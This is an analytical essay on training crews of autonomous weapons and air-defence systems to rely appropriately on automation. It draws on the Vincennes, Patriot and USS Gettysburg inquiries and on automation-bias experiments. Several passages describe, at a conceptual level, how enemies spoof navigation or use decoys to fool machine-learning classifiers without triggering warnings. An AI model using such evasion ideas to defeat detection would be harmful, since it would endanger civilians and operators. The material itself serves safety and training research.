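A crew can practise responding to a failure that the weapon reports. A warning light comes on, the operator carries out a drill, and an instructor can check whether the drill was right. If the failure goes undetected, the crew has no such cue and must doubt a display that looks normal, although it can't doubt everything all the time.

Warning lights can make this harder if crews misunderstand them. Suppose the enemy jams a drone's navigation on ten of 100 flights and spoofs it on another ten. The light comes on during nine of the jammed flights, one of the spoofed flights and none of the other 80. It stays dark on 90 flights, but the enemy is interfering on ten of these, nine times by spoofing. A crew that treats a dark light as proof of good navigation will be wrong on one in nine of those flights. The light is well worth having, but operators should learn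 which kinds of interference it can detect as well as what to do when it comes on.

Engineers try to close the gap with software that looks for abnormal data. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, a 2026 machine-learning paper, explains why this may not work. Most such software looks for data whose statistical pattern differs from normal. But in some situations that developers never saw, the system's behaviour has changed while its data still follow the normal pattern. The paper introduces eight test datasets for this problem, because most existing ones contain only anomalies that look different. It covers autonomous systems in general, without an enemy who is trying to make false data look ordinary. A successful enemy would presumably make detection even harder.

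Many failures fall in between. A weapon might report that its satellite signal is weak without reporting that its position is wrong, and a tired operator might dismiss the message as routine. For training, the important distinction is whether the people in charge receive a warning they can understand in time to act.

### When every weapon fails together

A cracked antenna on one drone is a single failure, and the crew can bring that drone back and send another. But if a decoy fools the software that every drone of that type uses, the replacement will make the same mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

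An average failure rate doesn't show how likely weapons are to fail together. Suppose a commander sends ten drones, each with a 10% chance of attacking the wrong object. If they fail independently, an average of one per mission will attack the wrong object, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If a single cause makes either all of them fail or none, the average is still one per mission, but on one mission in ten all ten drones attack the wrong objects. Sending more drones makes it less likely that independent failures will affect all of them, but it doesn't make a shared failure less likely, and it increases the harm when one happens. Real weapons will usually fall between these two cases.

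Wood (2026) warns in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that one mistake in a networked AI system can spread across many combat platforms. Links between weapons can also create faults that none of the weapons has alone. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of research by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes hidden interactions and feedback loops between autonomous systems, especially within a swarm. It adds that backup measures can make a system more complex or weaken human oversight. A second sensor helps if the first one breaks, but does little against a decoy that fools both.

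An operator who confirms one strange mistake should therefore suspect every weapon with the same software, and tell other units. This differs from the usual habit with ordinary equipment, which is to set aside the faulty item and carry on with the rest. Commanders need to know which of their weapons share software, maps or satellite signals, and who has the authority to halt the use of a whole type. Such an order is hard to give in the middle of a battle, since it may remove the unit's best weapon because of one report. It is easier to give in a force with several different kinds of weapon.

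Training can also become a common cause of error. If every crew learns from the same simulator that jamming always triggers a warning, every crew will take an unlit warning light to mean there is no jamming.

### Teaching the limits of an opaque system

The discussion so far has assumed that somebody knows how the weapon fails and could in principle tell the crew. Machine learning weakens that assumption. Engineers may know an opaque system's inputs and outputs without being able to explain how it gets from one to the other. In that case, nobody can give the instructor a complete list of its limits.

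*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), one of two studies of this problem that Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the UN institute, deals with predictability and understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so for reasons they can follow. According to Spazian and colleagues, both depend partly on the user's capacity to understand the system and on the environment, so engineers can't measure them once and treat them as fixed. A weapon may be predictable to an experienced crew in a desert and unpredictable to the same crew in a town. Training can improve the crew's understanding of the weapon but can't reduce the complexity of the environment.

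Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021) argues that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used, and that such data are scarce in war. Jamming leaves data incomplete or poor, spoofing makes them false, and a new decoy presents the software with something absent from its developers' data. When it announced the study, UNIDIR (2021) warned that autonomous systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

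Popular Science gives an example of how this affects a crew. If tests reveal that a targeting camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can learn to watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, the soldiers may have no reason to doubt the sensor until the shooting is over.

The claim that failures are "impossible to anticipate" is much more convincing about particular failures, such as which paint on which vehicle will fool the software next month, than about kinds of failure. Anyone can anticipate that an enemy will use decoys. Spazian and colleagues note that it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical fault they could not specifically have foreseen, yet those people knew that all autonomous systems fail, which may itself be a reason to expect harm. They add that people required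 to understand and anticipate such systems may bear a heavier burden of responsibility than users of conventional weapons. A government that imposes this burden should tell its crews honestly what is not known about the systems.

Wood proposes another way to prepare operators, comparing opaque systems to military dogs and their users to handlers. A handler can't see into a dog's mind but learns from long acquaintance when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks operators likewise need familiarity with a system more than a view of its inner workings. They should be present while engineers train it, find out what data the engineers use, and see what mistakes it makes and how they are corrected. They should also try to trick or "break" it. In the field, the operator decides whether to use the system and halts a strike that looks too dangerous, then afterwards helps technicians find out what went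 wrong.

This is more concrete than the directive's requirement of "appropriate understanding", and the attempts to break the system seem especially valuable, because someone who has fooled a classifier will probably find it easier to believe that an enemy can. But Wood only sketches the concept and does not test it. He concedes that new environments will always be difficult, that familiarity alone may not make behaviour predictable, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. He also worries that soldiers will become attached to their machines, and cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

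The comparison is weakest where the enemy deceives the system. A frightened dog may show its handler that something is wrong, but a classifier may give a good decoy exactly the same score as a real launcher, and that score would give the operator no cue for a "gut feeling". Before approving many new autonomous weapons for service, senior officials at the Department of Defense must verify that engineers can reprogram them fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, but a software update can change a weapon overnight in a way that a dog does not change, so an operator's experience of last month's software may mislead. Thousands of operators also cannot all sit beside the engineers. Some could, and then teach the rest, but what they passed on would be closer to ordinary instruction than to the familiarity Wood has in mind.

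Others think a crew needs to understand more of the machine's workings. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) puts openness first. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast from the British campaign group Article 36, consider it crucial that users understand their system. The disagreement matters most in new situations, because familiarity with past behaviour gives little guidance about a new kind of deception. A crew that knows the classifier relies on a vehicle's outline, for example, can at least work out that a different object with that outline might fool it. But a simplified explanation may be wrong, and Wood points out that it could create a false sense of security.

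In 2025 two researchers put the idea of mutual learning into a mathematical model. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, treat a person and an AI system as a pair that learn from each other. The model follows six quantities over time: human expertise, AI competence, shared awareness of the situation, the person's trust, the authority delegated to the AI, and the person's mental workload. Feedback in both directions raises human expertise and AI competence, while workload slows the person's learning and a volatile environment erodes the AI's competence. The rule for authority, with the weights from their example, is:

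Rate of change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Under one model, a team should give the AI more freedom as trust and shared awareness grow, and take it back when conditions become uncertain. Maathuis and Cools tried the model on a fictional plan to disable air defences in a coastal city with a cyber-attack, where the team had to weigh the military advantage against harm to civilians. The AI's authority rose gradually for 30 minutes, then fell sharply when trust collapsed. The military advantage outweighed the harm for only 44% of the planning period, so the proper response was to delay, abandon or revise the attack.

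The paper's own numbers show a weakness in this rule. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. Even if uncertainty jumped to 1, authority would still rise slightly, at 0.0175. In the simulation, authority did not fall until trust had collapsed. A real team that followed such a rule could go on delegating in conditions it already knew to be very uncertain, because it had learned to trust the machine. Someone would have to choose different weights to fix this.

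An enemy creates a deeper problem because the rule responds only to measured uncertainty. Jamming would raise that measurement, but unnoticed spoofing would not, so authority would stay where it was while the weapon behaved wrongly. Maathuis and Cools suggest connecting the model to a live feed of risk data, which would help only if the enemy had not corrupted that feed too.

The example used invented inputs and no human participants, so it illustrates what follows from the model's assumptions but provides no evidence that co-learning trains anyone. Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment with a simulated search-and-rescue robot in which co-learning improved people's understanding of their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. A course that aims only at understanding may therefore fail to improve performance.

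### Failures nobody has rehearsed

An enemy has a strong reason to look for failures that crews have never trained for. If a unit trains against three kinds of decoy, a fourth becomes more valuable to its opponent. On this view, training always prepares people for the previous deception, and may do harm by making them confident that they have seen everything. Holland Michel's studies support this view, and the same limit applies to Wood's handlers, who can only try the tricks they think of.

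The usual reply is that crews can prepare without a complete list of what can cause a failure. They can learn safe bounds, the conditions in which even a bad failure would do only tolerable harm, and the signs that something is wrong, whatever the cause. A driver can keep a safe distance and pull over at an odd noise without knowing every reason brakes fail.

Signs of trouble help when interference leaves a trace, such as a surge in alerts, two sensors that disagree, or a drone that reaches its assigned area five minutes early. A crew can learn to stop and check on any of these without knowing the cause. But a well-made deception may leave no trace the crew can see. And if crews always break off when two sensors disagree, an enemy can keep the weapons away just by making the sensors disagree. Instructors therefore have to teach crews when to continue despite a bad sign, which is harder than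 teaching a simple rule to stop.

Bounds can work even if nobody notices the failure, provided they don't depend on anything the enemy has corrupted. The edge of the search box exists only in the drone's navigation, so spoofing can move it. The battery limits how far the drone can fly even when its navigation is wrong. In still air, a drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour with ten minutes of power cannot get more than ten kilometres from its launch point. If there are no civilians or friendly troops within that distance, spoofing cannot lead the drone to them. The drawback is the short range. With 40 minutes of power, the drone could fly 40 kilometres, and the commander would have to rely on its navigation again.

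UNIDIR (2022) distinguishes three ways to control an autonomous weapon: through its parameters, its operating environment, and human interaction during use. Commanders set most of the bounds through the first two before launch, while operators look for signs of trouble during the attack. If an enemy can cut the operator's link to the weapon or falsify the information the operator sees, safety depends more on the commander's choices, which strengthens the case for training commanders properly. A 2016 paper, summarised in a catalogue of UNIDIR's publications (UNIDIR, 2021), suggested that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm.

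Bounds are easiest to teach for simple weapons. *Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes older defensive systems whose user stays on the spot, knows roughly where force will fall and can switch the system off. These systems target shells and missiles in the sky, so the user has a fair idea of what might trigger an attack. The user of a drone that searches a distant town for vehicles using a learned classifier has none of these advantages. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that AI-powered weapons need their own rules, partly because they may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions.

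The reply to the objection therefore holds well for a drone over an empty desert or a gun that fires only at missiles out at sea. It is much weaker in a town, where the nearest civilian may be 50 metres from the nearest launcher and almost any error is intolerable. A commander there has no safe bound to apply, and good training should teach commanders to recognise this and not launch the weapon.

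## Accident inquiries: Vincennes, Patriot and later friendly fire

Air-defence crews often face the same difficulty as a commander with a drone over a town. Their weapons can detect, classify and attack a target within seconds, in a sky that may be full of airliners and friendly aircraft. After a mistaken shootdown, investigators may have radar recordings, voice tapes and the crew's testimony, which let them compare the equipment's output with what people believed. Four shootdowns between 1988 and 2024 show several ways the two can differ, and what role training played.

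### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once.

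Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which recovered recordings from the ship's Aegis system. They showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but sailors in the combat information centre had reported that it was descending towards them, and one had reported a military code. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had fitted what they saw to what they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment". The crew had some reason to expect an attack, because an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, with two missiles the year before, killing 37 sailors. Stark's crew had not fired back.

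*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the case as a warning about algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. This slightly overstates what Aegis did, because it supplied correct data that people still had to interpret. The military code, for example, most likely came from a military aircraft at the airport, because an operator left the device that reads identification codes pointed there while he thought it was following the airliner. Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway later suggested a similar cause for the reports of a descent. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received correct data about the wrong plane.

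If these explanations are right, the sailors misunderstood how the system worked more than they distrusted it. An instructor can teach a crew that the code reader does not follow a target by itself, or that track numbers can change, but teaching people to stay calm when they think they have a few minutes to live is much harder. The design was also at fault, since the large screens did not show altitude and sailors had to read it from a smaller display.

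The Navy spent more than ten years studying what to change. According to *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), the Navy concluded that Aegis training should develop adaptive decision-making, the ability to act sensibly when a situation fits no drill, and should train whole teams as well as individuals. Team training matters here because one officer on the Vincennes suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but the attack went ahead.

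### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In automatic mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, because it selects and attacks targets unless the crew stop it. The crew sit in a closed control station and see aircraft only as symbols on a screen.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path matched the criteria for one. The Tornado also did not answer the battery's electronic query, to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about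 a minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for them. They had no data link to their headquarters, which might have given them a wider picture.

The crew followed their procedures, but the board criticised those procedures, the training, the breadth of the missile criteria and the rules for opening fire. Instructors had taught the crew to recognise generic threats, and had put less effort into the particular threats that Iraq posed or into identifying false alarms. The board also thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. A crew who knew how often such alarms were false, and how quickly the system could change a classification, would have had a reason to hesitate, though hesitating could have killed them if the alarm had been real.

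Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not yet intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once a launcher was ready. The officer had misjudged what the weapon would do if nobody intervened, which is the most basic thing an operator or commander has to know about it.

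The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation in the war as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software, in the unclassified summary of its report on the system's performance. This approach suited heavy missile attacks with fewer friendly aircraft in the air. In this war, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would have been wrong.

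The Board recommended giving operators more control over engagements. It also wanted simulators to present "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises" (quoted by Hawley and colleagues). The US Army's own board of inquiry was harsher, criticising "rote drills" and calling Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

### How automation turns operators into supervisors

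John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied these failures after Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, asked for help. The Army trained its Patriot crews at Fort Bliss, and Vane saw in the crews a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing experts and watching crews train.

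The team's explanation starts with how automation changes the operator's job. In a manual system, the operator finds, tracks and identifies targets, and learns something at each step. When a computer takes over those steps, the operator becomes a supervisor who must notice when the computer is wrong. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for rare errors. To recognise an error, they also need to understand the air battle well, and they no longer get much practice at that.

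Engineers automate a task because a computer does it better than a person, then leave a person in charge to catch the computer's mistakes. Hawley and colleagues call this the "Catch-22" of supervision. Operators who once did the task manually may still manage, but the next generation may never acquire the skill. The software filters out information before it reaches the screen, and a novice who never sees raw data can't learn to tell an airliner's pattern from a missile's. Hawley's team therefore asked whether trainees should first learn with less automation, but left the question open for research.

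Drill does not solve the problem because it suits tasks with fixed steps, such as setting up a Patriot battery, where an instructor can time crews and count their mistakes. An air battle has no fixed order, several courses of action may lead to a good result, and the right choice depends on clues that differ each time. A trainee could pass a test on every separate task and still, as the report puts it, be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. Good results in drills may do harm by persuading crews and their commanders that the unit is ready for combat.

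Instructors need many scenarios that present the same kind of problem in different forms, so recreating the mistakes of 2003 in a simulator is not enough. A crew who practise the Tornado incident often enough will recognise it and respond correctly, but they will have learned only one more routine. Hawley's team estimated that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees start responding to what they remember of the scenario instead of fighting the battle.

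The programme that the report proposed is demanding:

- Analysts should work out afresh what the supervisor's job involves, because updating the old list of operator tasks would miss the change in the job.
- Testers should push the system until it fails, and instructors should tell crews honestly when its recommendations are unreliable and why.
- Trainees should practise for long periods under an expert who explains why each decision was good or bad. Unsupervised sessions in a simulator do not count.
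- Crews should stay together long enough to learn how to question one another.
- The Army should treat the job as a profession, much as it treats its warrant officer pilots, who keep flying for their whole careers while other officers move on to staff posts.

All of this takes time, and the Army gave its crews little of it. The report compared how long people needed to qualify for four similar jobs in the mid-2000s.

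| Job | Approximate time to qualify | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | 8 months | 4 months of courses and as little as 4 months in a unit |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant (enlisted) | 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, and as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months | Several courses with service in a unit between them, often in lower positions |
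| US air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy and 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

Enlisted American soldiers spent fewer than ten weeks of the initial course learning to fight an air battle. Hawley and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or roughly two years of full-time work.

The table shows that the Army's training was short, but not that longer training prevents shootdowns. The report gives no accident rates for Israeli crews and does not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers had found the right length of training. The 5,000-hour rule comes from general research on expertise. The explanation of the drill problem is more convincing because it fits what both the British and the American inquiries found. However, nobody tested the proposed programme against the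 existing one.

### What became of the proposals

The public record covers the advice in more detail than the Army's response to it. Hawley and colleagues predicted that adaptive crews would remain the exception unless the Army changed the time it allowed for training, the quality of the training and the rewards for becoming an expert. A longer apprenticeship would leave units with fewer qualified crews on paper, which gives commanders a reason to resist it.

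Hawley was still critical about a decade later. He told Scharre that Patriot crews trained on easy scenarios, which let the Army believe the crews were better than they were. This suggests that the Army had not adopted the core of the programme by then, though it may have adopted parts of it. Hawley knew the subject as well as anyone, but he was also judging whether the Army had followed his own advice. Better evidence would be the current length of the courses, the number of scenarios and the results of crews who face surprises, but public accounts of the reform do not include these figures.

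### Comparing Patriot with Aegis

In November 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of automation bias by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita. It compares Patriot with Aegis because the two systems do similar work for different services. The Army relied heavily on Patriot's automatic mode and trained its crews to trust it. The Navy gave its captains several levels of automation to choose from and expected crews to understand the settings and adjust them to the situation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita concluded that an organisation's doctrine and training can make automation bias more or less likely.

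Aegis and Patriot can both fire automatically, so automation alone cannot explain a difference in how their crews behave. Such a difference would fit the history, since the Navy revised its training after the Vincennes incident, which came 15 years before the Patriot shootdowns.

But the services differ in more than training. A Patriot crew may have seconds to stop a ballistic missile, and in 2003 some batteries had lost contact with their headquarters. A cruiser has a large team and a captain with many years of service. The number of friendly aircraft nearby, the type of threat and the quality of the data links also vary between wars. With so few shootdowns in either service, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from training.

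### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

A month after CSET published its study, an Aegis crew made an error much like those of the Patriot crews. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and missiles at the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. One missile destroyed a jet just after its crew ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

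Two systems should have shown them otherwise: Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), an automatic query for friendly aircraft, and Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the Gettysburg's Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening and that its IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

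That belief matters because the lack of a friendly reply is good reason to suspect an aircraft only if IFF works. The crew also thought that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so to them a contact without a friendly label was almost certainly an enemy. In addition, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its own helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had equipment problems.

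Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, and for missing warning signs or failing to voice concerns. This looks like an unusual kind of automation bias, because the captain deliberately decided to fire, based on a tactical picture whose gaps he did not see. Teaching operators only not to follow the machine's recommendation blindly would have missed the problem, which was trusting that the machine had received all the information it needed.

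The crew also had little practice with the rest of the fleet, which knowledge of the Aegis settings could not replace. The Gettysburg's job was to direct air defence for the carrier and its other escorts, but she had spent seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with them. She had returned only days earlier and took no part in planning that night's attack on Yemen, and her captain was surprised to learn that some of the strike aircraft had been reassigned to defence. Before the deployment, the ships had trained together at sea for two days. An official told investigators that they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

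After the launch, someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the whole group, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. An order in those minutes might not have saved the first jet, but the ship had also targeted a third one. Supervision only works if people have practised stopping an attack they have just ordered.

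The investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain, who lost his post in January 2025. They judged his decision wrong given the "totality of information available". That standard is prone to hindsight, because they had months to assemble information that was scattered among tired sailors, several radio circuits and faulty displays. Their better argument, which does not depend on hindsight, was that he could have learned of the IFF and Link 16 faults beforehand and taken precautions. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame and wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from worn equipment and inexperience.

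The Navy's short public account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), leaves out the equipment. It lists the causes as a lack of integrated training, cohesion across the group, and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members firmly challenging a mistake. Yet officials told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. A reader of the short account could easily overestimate what better training would have achieved.

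The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone. Officials have not said publicly what these have changed, and the Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions.

### Friendly fire in the Iran war

A larger case occurred on 2 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian air attacks, and all six airmen survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in its announcement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), and promised more information after an investigation. By early December 2026, no findings had appeared in public.

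Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion*, a Bosnian report, says people familiar with the early findings told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had shot down the three American F-15Es. Many people had first suspected a Patriot battery. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, a Romanian account of the same story, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. If that is right, the immediate error was a pilot's, and automation on the ground may have had little to do with it. Until the investigators report, it would be a mistake to count this as another failure of automated air defence.

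The same caution applies to an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Reuters' *US F-16 pilot in good condition after fighter downed near Iran* (2026) reported that, according to the American military, the pilot was safe and the cause was under investigation. Iranian media gave two explanations, neither independently supported. They first credited Iran's air defences and then, according to Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 fighter jet downed by friendly fire over Strait of Hormuz* (2026), quoted a military spokesperson who blamed another American F-16.

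### Has automation worn down human control?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, argue in their 2021 report on air defence, *Meaning-less Human Control*, that decades of automation have reduced the operator's part in individual decisions to fire, until in some cases it means little. They say governments came to regard this as normal without openly debating it. The operator is still formally in charge but often lacks what, in their view, real control requires: a working knowledge of how the system selects targets and where it is weak, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to question the system's output in the time available.

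Training can give operators the knowledge they need, but it helps much less if the system hides the data or leaves them a minute to decide. On this view, armed forces use training to make an impossible job look possible, and then blame the operator when it goes wrong. The Tornado case supports this view well. The Patriot crew did what their instructors had taught them, and had neither the time nor the information to do much better.

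The best reply is that human control was never as good as this argument implies. On the Vincennes, people made the decision to fire and killed 290 people, even though the system's data were correct. The Gettysburg's captain also made his own decision. Giving people more control would not obviously have saved either aircraft, and a crew that stopped to examine each contact by hand might lose the ship to the first real missile. In the 14 months to December 2024, Houthi forces tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times. Bode and Watts concentrate on disasters, so their cases can't show how often an automated system, or the crew supervising it, prevented one. The CSET comparison adds that services can organise supervision in better and worse ways, which would be pointless if automation always made supervision meaningless.

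Bode and Watts could answer that a captain who decides from a false picture has control in name only, so the Gettysburg incident supports their argument. This is fair, but it also makes their case less about automation, because faulty equipment and poor coordination can give a commander a false picture even when every weapon is manual. Their point about time remains strong. If a system regularly leaves its crew less time than they need to check its output, no course will make them effective supervisors, and a government should say openly that it has decided to trust the machine. Training can help more when crews have minutes to spare and other sources to consult, as they did on both cruisers.

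### Faults in the place of an enemy

None of these inquiries found that an enemy had jammed or spoofed the equipment. Enemies were present in all four cases, and fear of them shaped what the crews expected, but the misleading information came from broken equipment, confusing displays, broad criteria and human error. The cases can therefore show how crews behave when their information is wrong, but not when an opponent is deliberately distorting it.

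A crew who get no friendly reply from an aircraft are in the same position whether its transponder has failed or jamming has drowned out the reply. The Gettysburg is therefore a reasonable guide to what partial jamming of IFF and Link 16 might do to a crew who don't know about it. But the cruiser's IFF failed for weeks, and some people aboard knew, so better reporting could have warned the sailors on duty. An enemy would prefer to cause the same loss for the first time in the middle of an attack, when there would be no earlier fault to report.

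Inquiries also cover only the crews who fired. In 2003 other Patriot crews may have received false alarms and held fire, perhaps because of their training or because the aircraft turned away in time. Without data on those crews, nobody can calculate how often a given kind of training prevents mistakes, and four shootdowns in 36 years are too few to show it. Researchers would have to give trained and untrained people the same faulty advice and compare how often each group acts on it.

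## Experiments: does training produce calibrated reliance?

Psychologists have made comparisons of this kind since the 1990s, mostly with students at simulated control panels. They give people an automated aid that usually works, make it fail at set moments, and count how many people notice. The studies are small, but researchers can randomly assign people to different kinds of training, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the training.

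Most of these studies count two kinds of mistake. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid gave no alarm. A commission error is following the aid's advice when that advice is wrong. Jamming that hides a contact from a weapon's crew makes omission errors more likely, while decoys and false positions make commission errors more likely.

### Telling people about automation bias

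In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, Linda Skitka first measured how an aid changes behaviour. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target, reported their position at points on a map and watched a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

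The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for students without it. An aid can therefore improve a crew's average performance but make the crew perform worse when the aid fails, and an enemy tries to cause more of those failures.

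The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still relied on it too much, so teaching them only the true figure might have made the problem worse.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. All of them knew the aid was fallible. One group learned only that they could check its instructions against the gauges and map, while a second learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, and heard an explanation of automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

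Out of six wrong instructions, crews who could check followed 3.84 on average, crews who had to check followed 3.31, and crews who had heard the explanation followed 2.59. Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. It cut commission errors by about a third, or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, which is a sizeable effect for a change in spoken instructions, but these crews still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and none of the remedies reduced them. One plausible reason is that checking an instruction takes a moment, while noticing an unannounced event takes constant attention to everything.

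Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member had a measurable effect. A companion NASA study of pilots in two-person crews also found automation bias, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. Skitka's pairs were students who had just been put together for the session, and the second student spent much of it doing multiplication problems. The experiment shows that adding a second person is not enough, but it doesn't test a team that has learned to challenge its own members, so it is not good evidence against the US Navy's faith in "forceful backup". A journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), appears to report the same experiment.

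The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 cautions against over-reliance. Such a general order to be careful resembles the instruction that crews must check, which did little in the experiment. Explaining how people go wrong worked better, at least for an hour or so.

Skitka counted the wrong instructions that students followed, but not the correct ones that they rejected, so the results don't show whether the explanation produced calibrated reliance or just more suspicion. Consider again a system that labels 100 radar contacts, and suppose that operators accept 64% of its wrong labels before training and 43% afterwards, as in Skitka's experiment. If 95 labels are right, training reduces the operators' errors from 3.2 to 2.2. But if it also makes them reject 2% of the correct labels, they make 4.1 errors, more than before training. If an enemy interferes and only 60 labels are right,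 the same training reduces errors from about 26 to about 18, even when rejected correct labels are included. The same course could therefore do slight harm in peacetime and a lot of good in war, and a test that counted only one kind of error would not reveal this.

### Letting trainees meet failures

Letting people experience an aid's failure takes more preparation than telling them it can fail. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology spent several years finding out what the experience adds.

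*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom the experimenters later excluded. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, in which valves leaked and sensors broke. An aid sounded an alarm for each fault, diagnosed it and proposed a repair. The students practised finding faults alone on the first day and trained with the aid on the second. The experimenters warned all of them that the aid might fail. It then worked perfectly throughout training for half the students. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenters made sure the students knew it had missed them.

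During the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed its first fault after nine correct diagnoses. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. The second group had also looked at the system's readings more often during quiet periods, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

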